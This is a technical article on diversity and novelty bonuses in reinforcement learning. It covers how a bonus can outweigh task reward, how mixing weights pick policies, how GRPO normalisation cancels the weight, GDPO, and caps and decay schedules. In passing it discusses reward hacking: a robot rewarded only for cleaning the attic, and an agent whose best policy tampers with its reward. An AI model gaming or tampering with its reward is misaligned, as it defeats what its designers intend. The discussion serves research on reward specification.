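# Diversity bonuses and task reward in reinforcement learning: how the bonus can take over, and how weights and constraints limit it

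## Task rewards, diversity bonuses and what it means for a bonus to dominate

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical scores called rewards. The agent starts in some state (a board position, the joint angles of a robot, the text of a prompt), takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

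The sum is usually a discounted one. A factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward according to how late it arrives, so that with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The expected return of a policy π is the average of this discounted sum over everything that chance may do:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\right]$$

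Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first state-action pair, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also write the return in terms of a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Up to a constant factor, the return is the sum of each pair's reward times its occupancy. Two policies can therefore earn the same return while visiting quite different states and actions, so diversity need not lower the return.

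The task reward is a signal, such as a game score, forward speed or a correct answer, that stands for what the designer wants done. A diversity bonus is extra reward for behaving differently from other policies, from other responses or from the agent's own past. Many papers call the task reward the extrinsic reward and the bonus an intrinsic reward. Adding the bonus to the task reward can change which behaviour earns the most in total.

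### Why designers pay for difference

One reason to add a diversity bonus is robustness. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a forest with several paths through it. An ordinary agent learns the shortest path and fails if that path closes. An agent that has also learned longer paths can switch to one of them.

Exploration is an older reason for adding a bonus. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the task reward is so rare that random trial and error hardly ever finds it. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This makes it more likely to find the task reward.

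With language models, the worry is that answers become too similar. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct four times where to shop online for a leather wallet and got "Amazon" every time. When they trained a smaller model of the same family on quality scores alone, its count of distinct answers on a novelty benchmark fell from 5.28 to 2.08. *UpSkill* (2026) illustrates the cause with a question to which "yes" is right 70 per cent of the time. A model rewarded for being right on a single try does best by always answering "yes". This does little harm if the user wants one answer, but more if she wants ten story ideas or can check a hundred attempts at a proof.

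### Four kinds of diversity bonus

A discriminator reward pays a policy for being recognisable. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained one network to carry many behaviours, which they call skills. At the start of each episode the program draws a label z at random, and the agent acts under that label until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, takes in each state that the agent visits and estimates which label is in force. The bonus is

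$$\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the true label and p(z) is the chance of drawing that label in the first place. With ten equally likely labels, a state that gives the label away completely pays log 10, or about 2.3. A state that all ten skills visit equally often pays nothing, and a misleading state costs something. The discriminator works from states because some actions leave no trace: an onlooker cannot tell how hard a robot arm squeezes a cup that does not move. Eysenbach and colleagues used no task reward at all. Their simulated "half cheetah" learned to run forwards, to run backwards and to fall over, and the bonus has no term that marks the last of these as worse.

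Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, compare policies by their averages. They describe each pair of state and action by a list of features φ, such as the positions and velocities of the joints. Averaging those features over a policy's occupancy measure gives its expected features ψ. At every step policy i then receives

$$\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi^{i}-\psi^{j})$$

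where j is the policy whose averages lie nearest to its own. The expression is the gradient of half the squared distance between the two averages, so a policy that climbs it moves away from its neighbour. Suppose the only feature is the height of the left foot, and policy i averages 0.5 where its neighbour averages 0.2. Each step then pays policy i 0.3 times the current height of its foot. It earns more by doing more of whatever already sets it apart.

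Novelty of visited states compares the agent with its own past. Where states are few enough to count, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists two common forms:

$$\frac{1}{n(s)}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

with n(s) the number of visits to state s so far. Under the square-root form the first visit pays 1 and the hundredth pays 0.1. In a video game hardly any screen recurs exactly, and a literal count would stay near one for ever. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) substitutes a pseudo-count, which comes from a statistical model of the screens: if the model's probability for a screen barely rises after one more sighting, the pseudo-count for that screen is high.

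For language models the comparison usually runs among several responses to one prompt. Li and colleagues score response $y_i$ in a group of n by its average distance from the rest:

$$\mathrm{Div}(y_i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

In this system, a trained classifier sets d to 1 if two responses differ in meaning and to 0 if they do not. If two of four jokes about programming make the same pun on "bug", those two score 2/3 each and the other two score 1 each.

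What the bonus rewards depends on the choice of d. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of unshared four-word sequences and trained on competition mathematics, the model often earned the bonus by writing in another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead uses a judge model to label genre, style, tone and named entities. A group of responses can also receive a single score. DQO, which *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes, uses the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix of similarities between responses. The determinant shrinks towards zero as responses become duplicates.

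The novelty bonus for a state shrinks with each visit, so it fades over training unless the visit counts restart every episode. By contrast, a discriminator reward, a feature distance or a dissimilarity score keeps adding reward for as long as the policies or responses remain different.

These bonuses differ from the entropy term that many training algorithms already contain, which rewards randomness in the choice of single actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes that term as αH(π). Suppose one policy always walks left down a hallway and another always walks right. Neither has any randomness in its actions, but a discriminator can easily separate them because they finish at opposite ends. A third policy that tosses a coin at every step has the highest possible action entropy, yet it tends to stay near the middle. The hallway example comes from *Defining and Characterizing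 Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which uses it for a related point about mixing policies. Eysenbach and colleagues use both a discriminator reward and a separate entropy term, with a scale of 0.1, in their method.

### The mixed objective as a claim about what is wanted

The plainest way to combine the two payments is to add them. Write $J_T$ for the expected return from the task reward alone and $J_D$ for the expected return from the diversity bonus alone. The agent then maximises the mixed objective

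$$J_\lambda(\pi)=J_T(\pi)+\lambda J_D(\pi),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

where λ is the mixing weight. Addition is not the only option. Li and colleagues multiply quality by diversity, and so does a training method in *Creative Priming* (2026).

Setting the weight λ is a judgement about how much diversity is worth relative to the task. Reinforcement learning rests on what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, that all people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines this claim. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who writes a goal in this form accepts that any two outcomes can be compared and any two goods measured on a common scale. So a designer who sets λ to 0.5 treats two units of diversity as worth one unit of task reward at every level of both, even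 when the task is not done at all.

Most designers who add a novelty bonus would deny that they want novelty for its own sake, and they have a case. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Work on "optimal rewards", reviewed in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), selects reward functions by how well the agents that follow them fare, and concludes that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ by degree rather than in kind. On that view, a novelty bonus is an aid to learning the task.

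An ordinary training algorithm receives only the sum of the task reward and the bonus, so the best policy under training is the one that maximizes that sum, whatever the designer meant the bonus to do. Predicting the policy's behaviour therefore requires treating the bonus as part of the specification.

### A definition of domination

Domination occurs when the mixed objective ranks one policy above another that earns clearly more task reward, because of the bonus. In symbols, the bonus dominates at weight λ and margin ε > 0 if there are policies A and B such that

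$$J_T(A)\ge J_T(B)+\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad J_\lambda(B)>J_\lambda(A)$$

Substituting the definition of $J_\lambda$ into the second condition gives

$$\lambda\,[J_D(B)-J_D(A)]>J_T(A)-J_T(B)\ge\varepsilon$$

The left side is B's weighted bonus advantage over A, and it must exceed B's shortfall in task reward. We need no separate test for "because of the bonus", since A ranks above B when λ = 0. Most diversity bonuses change during training, as the discriminator learns, the other policies shift or the counts grow, so the comparison makes sense only if we use the same frozen version of the bonus for both A and B.

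The definition of a dominating bonus is modeled on work by Skalse and colleagues, who call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms of equal value but earns reward only for the attic. It therefore earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although its owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

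Without the margin ε, almost any bonus worth adding would count as dominating somewhere, even if the disagreement with the task reward were tiny. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), two reward functions avoid every such disagreement only if they order all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. They also propose a margin as a way to soften the definition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their second theorem, which covers finite sets of policies, with a corrected condition. If the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, some non-trivial reward orders the policies differently from the task reward without ever contradicting it. The theorem shows only that such a reward exists, and gives no reason to think that a particular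 diversity bonus yields one.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead count a result as reward hacking when optimising the stand-in reward produces a policy with lower true reward than a reference policy. For a diversity bonus, the obvious reference is a policy trained on the task reward alone.

A bonus does harm when it changes the optimum, so that the policy that maximises $J_\lambda$ falls short of the best task return by ε or more. If $J_\lambda$ and the task return only disagree about which of two bad policies is better, no harm is done. Whether the optimum changes depends on the environment as well as the bonus. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) claims to prove in an appendix that a bonus which depends only on the state never changes the optimal policy. This does not hold in general, because the policy determines which states the agent visits.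 For example, if there is a task reward of 1 behind the left door and a bonus of 2 in the room behind the right door, the policy that maximises $J_\lambda$ with λ = 1 goes right.

Even a large bonus weight does not always change which policies are optimal. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves that no weight changes the set of optimal policies in an idealised copying task with dense task reward, provided that copying more symbols correctly never lowers the bonus.

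### Distractions and accepted losses

If a bonus changes which policy is optimal, more training won't fix the problem, and a better optimiser will only reach the wrong policy sooner. Some poor task scores, though, occur because the bonus delays learning without changing the optimal policy. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a map that has task rewards at the top and a long corridor at the bottom, where every square is new at the start. The agent can raise its total reward by moving along the corridor, away from the task. If the bonus depends on visit counts, it shrinks as the agent revisits those squares, and with enough time the task rewards should outweigh it.

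That recovery depends on the bonus fading, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that some bonuses don't fade. A bonus for surprise can fail to distinguish what the agent has yet to learn from what is simply random. In the classic example, Burda and colleagues gave a curiosity-driven agent a "noisy TV" and an action to change the channel. The agent can keep earning the bonus from the screen indefinitely, even though the screen does nothing for the task.

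Training may fail to find the best policy under a reward even when that policy solves the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports an agent whose best policy tampers with the reward once or twice an episode and still solves the task, but PPO, a standard training algorithm, failed to learn the task. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives a plausible mechanism for language models. On hard problems, correct answers are rare and varied answers are easy to produce, so training may optimize a model for the diversity reward even if the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, as the paper claims its own bonus does.

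One way to check whether the bonus dominates is to train a second policy on the task reward alone and score both policies on the same frozen mixed objective. Suppose the second policy earns clearly more task reward. If it also scores higher on the mixed objective, training on that objective failed to find a better policy. If it scores lower, the bonus dominates. Task scores alone can't distinguish these cases. For example, Chen and colleagues found that PPO with the task reward alone did far better on the Atari game *James Bond* than PPO with an added novelty bonus, but they suggest only that the bonus may have distracted the agent.

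The designer may also agree to some loss of task return. Zahavy and colleagues let each policy fall to a chosen share of the best task return, and Kumar and colleagues allow a fixed shortfall. They want the agent to learn a longer path through the forest even though it is worse on an ordinary day. If the designer set the minimum at 90 per cent in advance, a policy that reaches 92 per cent is acceptable. The same policy might come out of a run with a carelessly chosen λ, where nobody had decided to give up 8 per cent of the return for variety, and then it could well count as domination. The behaviour is identical in both cases, so the designer has to choose ε, preferably before she sees the results.

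## How a mixing weight decides which behaviour wins

Suppose an agent can choose among only three policies, and the diversity bonus is fixed so that their returns stay constant. Policy A earns a task return of 10 and a diversity return of 0, policy B earns 6 and 3, and policy C earns 0 and 8. The mixed objective adds λ times the diversity return to the task return, so the totals are 10, 6 + 3λ and 8λ.

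| λ | A | B | C | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 4 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | A |
| 1.2 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.6 | A |
| 1.25 | 10 | 9.75 | 10 | A and C |
| 1.3 | 10 | 9.9 | 10.4 | C |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 | C |

A wins when λ is below 1.25, and C wins above that. B never wins, because it overtakes A only when λ passes 1.33, and by then C is ahead of both.

A designer who tries weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 therefore sees task returns of 10, 10 and 0. She cannot predict the collapse from the first two returns, because the agent behaves the same way in both runs even as A's lead over C shrinks. Domination, as defined earlier, begins just before the collapse, at λ = 1.2, where C overtakes B. It does no harm at that point because A still ranks first.

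### Why the compromise never wins

Many designers who ask for some variety would choose B, but no weight selects it. The reason can be seen by plotting each policy as a point, with task return on the horizontal axis and diversity return on the vertical. All points with the same total lie on a straight line, and λ sets its slope. Maximising the total means moving that line outwards, without changing its slope, until it reaches the last policy it will touch.

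The last point the line touches always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. The edge of the hull from A to C passes through (6, 3.2). B is just inside it at (6, 3), so the line always touches A or C after B. If B's diversity return were 3.5 instead of 3, B would lie outside that edge and would win for λ between about 1.14 and 1.33.

B is still a reasonable choice among the three, since neither of the others beats it on one return without losing on the other. Policies with this property make up the Pareto front. A weighted sum finds only the policies on the front that also lie on the hull, however finely the designer varies the weight. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, discussed this problem for optimisation in general, where weighted sums were already a standard way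 to trace the front. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) extended the criticism to reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. They argue that collapsing several returns into one number has "fundamental limitations" as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies, and that a system should produce a set of policies for someone to choose from.

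Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, report that such functions still often struggle to approximate the front in environments with discrete states and actions. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, compares the weighted sum with three other ways of making a single score and notes that the choice of formula affects whether a search can reach points like B.

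One defence of the weighted sum is that B isn't the best compromise if only averages matter. An agent that randomly picks A for 60 per cent of episodes and C for 40 per cent earns an average task reward of 6 and an average diversity bonus of 3.2, which beats B. I doubt many designers would be satisfied with this, since two episodes in five would earn no task reward. Training on the weighted sum wouldn't produce this mixture either. At λ = 1.25 every mixture of A and C scores the same as A or C alone, and at any other weight one of the two alone scores higher.

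### Scale and frequency

The threshold of 1.25 depends on the units of the two rewards. If we divide every task reward by 10, A earns 1 instead of 10, and C wins once 8λ exceeds 1, so the threshold falls to 0.125. The task and the task reward's ranking of the policies stay the same, but a weight of 0.5 that was safe before now selects C. A reported λ therefore means little unless the paper also gives the typical size of both rewards.

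How often each reward arrives matters as much as its size. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 at the end of a 200-step episode, and the weighted bonus gives 0.02 at every step. Each bonus is one-fiftieth of the task reward, but over the episode the bonuses add up to 4, four times the task reward. Discounting makes the imbalance worse because the task reward comes last. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total at the start of the episode is about 1.73 for the bonus and 0.14 for the task reward.

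If success ends the episode, the bonus also rewards the agent for delaying success. Without discounting, an agent that finishes at step 50 collects 1 + 50 × 0.02 = 2, while one that wanders for all 200 steps without finishing collects 200 × 0.02 = 4. This can happen even if the bonus is the same in every state. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports a lower score with a bonus on the Atari game *Q\*bert*, where the model used to compute the bonus adapted too slowly to a dramatic change in the game and gave almost every state a nearly equal bonus. A uniform bonus doesn't guide exploration, but it still rewards staying alive in a game of variable length.

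### One weight across sixty Atari games

The best-known test of fixed weights is *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019). Earlier papers on exploration bonuses had used different learning algorithms and different amounts of training, so their scores could not be compared. The team tested every bonus with the same agent, Rainbow, and the same 200 million frames of play. They later extended the comparison to 60 games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021, presented at a conference in 2020).

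The experiment compared four bonuses. Two used pseudo-counts, with different statistical models of the screen (CTS and PixelCNN). ICM rewarded errors in predicting what an action would do. Random network distillation (RND) rewarded errors in predicting the output of a randomly initialised network, because those errors are large on unfamiliar screens. For comparison, the same agent played with ε-greedy exploration, which occasionally takes a random action and adds nothing to the reward.

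A weight tuned for one bonus can't simply be copied to another. Taïga and colleagues first tuned each bonus's weight on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the best values were 0.00005 for RND, 0.0005 for CTS, 0.005 for ICM and 0.1 for PixelCNN. The largest was 2,000 times the smallest, although the game and agent were the same. CTS and PixelCNN put their pseudo-counts through the same formula, yet their best weights differed by a factor of 200. The search for PixelCNN did not go below 0.05, so the true gap could be smaller.

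On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the CTS, PixelCNN and RND bonuses all averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy. That advantage disappeared on the other six games with hard exploration and sparse rewards, and ε-greedy did better than the bonuses on *Gravitar*.

Across the whole set, the bonuses raised scores on a few games and lowered them by a roughly equal amount on others. Some differences on individual games were large. After 50 million frames, the CTS agent scored 4.6 on *Robotank*, while ε-greedy scored 62.2. RND matched ε-greedy on that game but scored 2,087 on *Chopper Command*, where ε-greedy scored 6,438. On *Seaquest*, CTS scored 19,228 and ε-greedy scored 4,916.

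A weight chosen on *Montezuma's Revenge* may not suit a game like *Robotank*, so Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five other games, including *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Seaquest*. CTS improved further on *Seaquest*, but the overall result did not change. This check is weakened by a detail in the appendix. The best weight for each bonus was the smallest in the new search (0.0001 for CTS and 0.00005 for RND), so an even smaller weight might have done better. That would be little evidence for the bonuses, though, because a weight of zero is ε-greedy.

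The cause of the losses is less certain. Taïga and colleagues suggest that bonuses skew the reward landscape, which sounds like domination, but their game scores alone cannot rule out delay. In runs of a billion frames, scores on the easier games kept rising under all the methods, as one would expect if some of the loss was delay. They also suggest that a bonus may help Rainbow less because Rainbow replays important experiences more often.

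NoisyNets, which adds adjustable noise to the network's parameters and uses no bonus, gave the steadiest gains over ε-greedy. Taïga and colleagues point out that it optimises the true game reward. This is a good argument for exploring without changing the objective where that is enough, though NoisyNets did worse than the leading bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Chen and colleagues instead argue from the benchmark that the best λ differs between tasks and may change within a training run. They report steadier results over 61 Atari games when the training algorithm adjusts the balance between bonus and task reward automatically. Zahavy and colleagues also compared a range of fixed weights with their constrained method.

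### How GRPO can cancel the weight

So far a larger λ has always meant a stronger bonus. In one of the most common ways of training language models, this can fail. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and gives each a reward $r_i$. It then converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

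Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps advantages on a similar scale whether a prompt's reward differences are large or small.

Now let the reward be $r_i=T_i+\lambda D_i$. Here $T_i$ is an outcome reward, which checks only the final answer and pays 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and $D_i$ is the response's diversity score. Suppose that all the responses to a prompt get the same task reward T. The mean reward is then $T+\lambda\bar D$, with $\bar D$ the average diversity score. T drops out of the numerator, and because adding a constant does not change a spread, the standard deviation is λ times that of the diversity scores, $\sigma_D$:

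$$A_i=\frac{\lambda(D_i-\bar D)}{\lambda\,\sigma_D}=\frac{D_i-\bar D}{\sigma_D}$$

The weight has cancelled.

Take four wrong answers with diversity scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is √0.05, or about 0.224. The advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They are the same for λ = 10 and for λ = 0.0001. At λ = 0 all four rewards are equal and the prompt has no effect on the policy at all, so any positive weight, however tiny, takes the bonus from nothing to full strength. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G. The advantages are then about ±1.16 and ±0.39, and λ cancels just the same.)

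If two of four answers are correct and there is no bonus, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1. With the bonus, the most unusual of four wrong answers gets a larger advantage than that, so training reinforces it more strongly than a correct answer to a problem the model solves half the time.

A small weight limits the effect of diversity when the task rewards differ. With the same four diversity scores and λ = 0.1, but with the first two answers correct, the advantages become about 0.98, 1.02, −1.02 and −0.98, so diversity barely affects them. When every answer fails, the diversity score alone determines the update at the same λ. A designer who inspects only prompts with differing task rewards would miss this and conclude that 0.1 is a cautious choice.

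Such prompts are common when the problems are hard. A model that solves a problem on one try in twenty will fail all eight independent tries about 66 per cent of the time. The same cancellation happens on easy problems when every answer is right, but there the bonus only affects which correct answers the model favours.

The effect might help exploration. With the task reward alone, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, and a push towards unusual answers might lead it to the right one. But the designer can't control how strong the push is, and nothing ties it to getting closer to the right answer.

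This failure also differs from domination. With a small λ, the mixed objective may rank policies almost exactly as the task reward does, but GRPO does not optimize that objective exactly because it divides each prompt's contribution by a different number. Checking that λ is small compared with the task reward is sensible for an ordinary weighted sum, but it will not reveal this problem.

### When the weight survives

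The weight $\lambda$ cancels only if the advantage is divided by the standard deviation. Without that division, the advantage of a response in a group with equal task rewards is $\lambda(D_i-\bar D)$. Programs often add a small constant ε₀ (distinct from the margin ε) to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The denominator is then $\lambda\sigma_D+\varepsilon_0$, so the weight no longer cancels exactly. With ε₀ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, this lowers the top advantage only from 1.342 to 1.336. The constant matters once it is comparable in size to $\lambda\sigma_D$.

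A gate that gives the bonus only to correct answers removes the problem when every answer to a prompt is wrong, because all the rewards are then 0. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* uses such a gate and puts its weighted sum into the formula above. λ still cancels when every answer is correct. Training recipes that discard prompts whose answers all have the same outcome avoid both cases, provided that they compare task rewards rather than total rewards.

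The table below gives the advantage of the most unusual answer in the group of four wrong answers. The last row uses a method, described later, that normalises each reward separately.

| Rule | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Same, with a constant of 0.01 in the denominator | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| No division | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Bonus for correct answers only | 0 | 0 |
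| Normalise each reward first, then apply λ | 0.134 | 0.0134 |

The evidence for dropping the division by the standard deviation, which looks like the simplest repair, is mixed. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator and found that reward models give very similar scores to similar images. The standard deviation is then close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small, often meaningless differences. When they trained the generator to render text correctly, removing the division raised its score on HPSv3, a measure of human preference not used in the training, from 8.11 to 8.32. Text accuracy hardly changed (0.93 before, 0.92 after). The generator had scored 9.70 on HPSv3 before this training, so most of the drop remained.

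Removing the division backfired in another setting. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, name Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-v3.2 as versions without it, and test the change on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model learning to call software tools. One reward scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3, and another gave 1 for the right output format. Ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76 per cent of the time. Without the division the figure was 0 per cent, averaged over five runs, while accuracy fell only from 30.2 to 29.3 per cent.

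Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The cancellation suggests another explanation, which they do not test. When all the responses to a prompt are equally correct, division makes the small format reward affect training as much as a large reward would. Without division, its effect stays small. If this explanation is right, the amplification that makes a diversity bonus dangerous was also helping the model learn the format.

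### Normalising each reward by itself

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to change the order of operations. Their method, also called GDPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group and only then applies the weights. For a task reward and a diversity bonus this gives

$$A_i=\frac{T_i-\bar T}{\sigma_T}+\lambda\,\frac{D_i-\bar D}{\sigma_D}$$

If all four answers are wrong, the task part is zero (a small constant in the denominator avoids 0/0) and the diversity part is λ times the earlier numbers. The weight therefore scales the advantages again, and at λ = 0.1 they are about ±0.13 and ±0.04.

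GDPO then subtracts the average advantage of the whole training batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. That divisor is the same for every prompt, so failed prompts keep their modest influence relative to the others. λ would cancel again only if every prompt in the batch had equal task rewards across its responses.

Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to fix a different fault. Suppose two responses each face two tests worth 1 point. If one response fails both tests, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one or both. GDPO gives it twice as much for passing both as for passing one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls this fault "reward collapse". *Decomposer* (2026), on turning symbolic music into programs, describes a problem closer to the one discussed here. If the rewards are summed before they are normalised, one that varies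 a lot can dominate the advantage even when the others have a meaningful share of the weight.

In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO (32.8 per cent against 30.2) and produced the right format more often (81 per cent of the time against 76). Liu and colleagues also trained three models on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward is not a diversity bonus, but like many diversity bonuses it is much easier to obtain than the reward for a correct answer.

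GDPO's separate normalisation reduced the conflict between the two rewards in these experiments but did not resolve it. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the largest model solved 55.4 per cent before training, 50.2 per cent after GRPO and 53.1 per cent after GDPO. The other two models also lost accuracy under both methods, but less under GDPO. Accuracy rose on several other benchmarks, and GRPO was slightly ahead on a few.

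When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of over-long AIME answers changed little, by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO and by 1.3 and 0.6 under GDPO. It clearly rose only when the weight reached 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the rewards, since a model will learn to earn an easy reward almost regardless of its weight.

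Cancellation could explain part of the GRPO result but not GDPO's, where the weight does not cancel. The three-policy example suggests a simpler explanation: if the same behaviour has the highest total over a wide range of weights, moving the weight within that range changes nothing, but a small step beyond it changes the behaviour a great deal. The authors eventually used a gate that rewards brevity only when the answer is correct.

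Separate normalisation is also open to an objection in principle, because it changes the effective weight on diversity from prompt to prompt. In raw units that weight is $\lambda\sigma_T/\sigma_D$, which is 0.22 with λ = 0.1, half the answers correct and the diversity scores used above. A designer who really means T + λD wants responses with equal totals to get equal advantages. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that summing first does this for any two responses in a group, however they earned their totals, though it counts this as lost information.

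The method also discards how much the responses differ. Diversity scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce the same normalised values as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Four near-copies would therefore receive the same bonuses as four widely varied responses, which is the amplification that He and colleagues criticise. A designer who uses GDPO with a diversity bonus would benefit from setting a lower limit on $\sigma_D$.

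He and colleagues compute the advantage from the task reward and, where it is positive, multiply it by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, instead of adding the two signals. The distance is never negative, so multiplying by it cannot make a negative advantage positive. If every task reward in the group is the same, the advantages are all zero and stay zero. One reason they give for this design is that there is no λ to choose. However, the advantage is relative to the group, so if all the images are poor but their scores differ slightly, some still have positive advantages and can gain from being unusual.

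### Caps, running averages and schedules

Designers who keep the weighted sum can limit the bonus in several ways, of which a cap on the total bonus per episode gives the clearest guarantee. If every policy's bonus return lies between 0 and $D_{\max}$, the bonus can add at most $\lambda D_{\max}$ to a policy's total, so the policy that maximises the total has a task return at most $\lambda D_{\max}$ below the best achievable. If the task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, a weighted cap $\lambda D_{\max}$ of 0.05 limits the loss to five percentage points of success rate.

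A cap on diversity can even make the compromise policy, B, win. Suppose each policy's diversity is constant across episodes and the score counts at most 3 of it. C's total falls from 8λ to 3λ, so it can no longer beat B, and B wins whenever λ exceeds 1.33. The capped score can select a point inside the hull because it is no longer a weighted sum of the original returns. However, the agent gains nothing from diversity beyond 3, and the designer has to know in advance that 3 is about right.

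Clipping each step's bonus is more common but protects less, since a limit of 0.02 per step still allows a total of 4 over 200 steps. It does stop a single extreme value, such as a huge prediction error, from dominating an update. Clipping can also work against the task when it is applied to the task reward. Atari agents usually train on game rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so a 1,000-point reward counts the same as a 10-point one. Taïga and colleagues clipped the game reward but not the bonus in their RND runs.

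PPO and GRPO use another kind of clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy's probabilities. It slows the policy's shift towards behaviour that earns the bonus, but does not change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Running normalisation deals with the problem of units by dividing a reward by a running estimate of how much the reward or its return varies. Burda and colleagues did this for the RND bonus so that one setting could work across different games. If the designer also normalises the task reward, dividing that reward by 10 no longer shifts the threshold.

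The drawback of dividing each reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation is that the weight in raw units then depends on the agent's experience. If a novelty bonus fades and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1, the program multiplies the bonus by a factor ten times larger than before once the estimate catches up. This undoes part of the decline that was supposed to let the task reward guide behaviour again. Sparse task rewards are also a problem because their standard deviation is zero before the first success, so the estimate gives no basis for deciding how much a success should count.

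Decay schedules lower λ as training goes on. If the three-policy example starts at λ = 2 and the weight halves every million steps, C has the highest total for about the first 680,000 steps, and A has it from then on. If λ reaches zero, the final objective is the task reward alone, so the bonus cannot change which policy is optimal. This is a useful safeguard when the bonus is meant only to help the agent explore.

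Decaying the bonus weight to zero does not ensure that the agent finds the optimum. An agent that has settled on C collects no task reward, so when the bonus fades it may have nothing to lead it towards A. The schedule also follows elapsed time rather than the agent's progress. If it ends before the agent has discovered the task reward, the agent loses the bonus while it still needs it, and if it ends too late, the agent spends the extra time on C. If the designer wants variety in the finished system, as with story ideas or spare routes through a forest, decaying the weight to zero also removes the reward for maintaining that variety.

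With GRPO, a schedule that lowers λ may not reduce the bonus's influence as much as expected. If λ falls from 0.1 to 0.001 over a run, with no stabilising constant and no gate, the most unusual of those four wrong answers still has an advantage of 1.34 at the end.

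## Bonuses designed to leave the best policy unchanged

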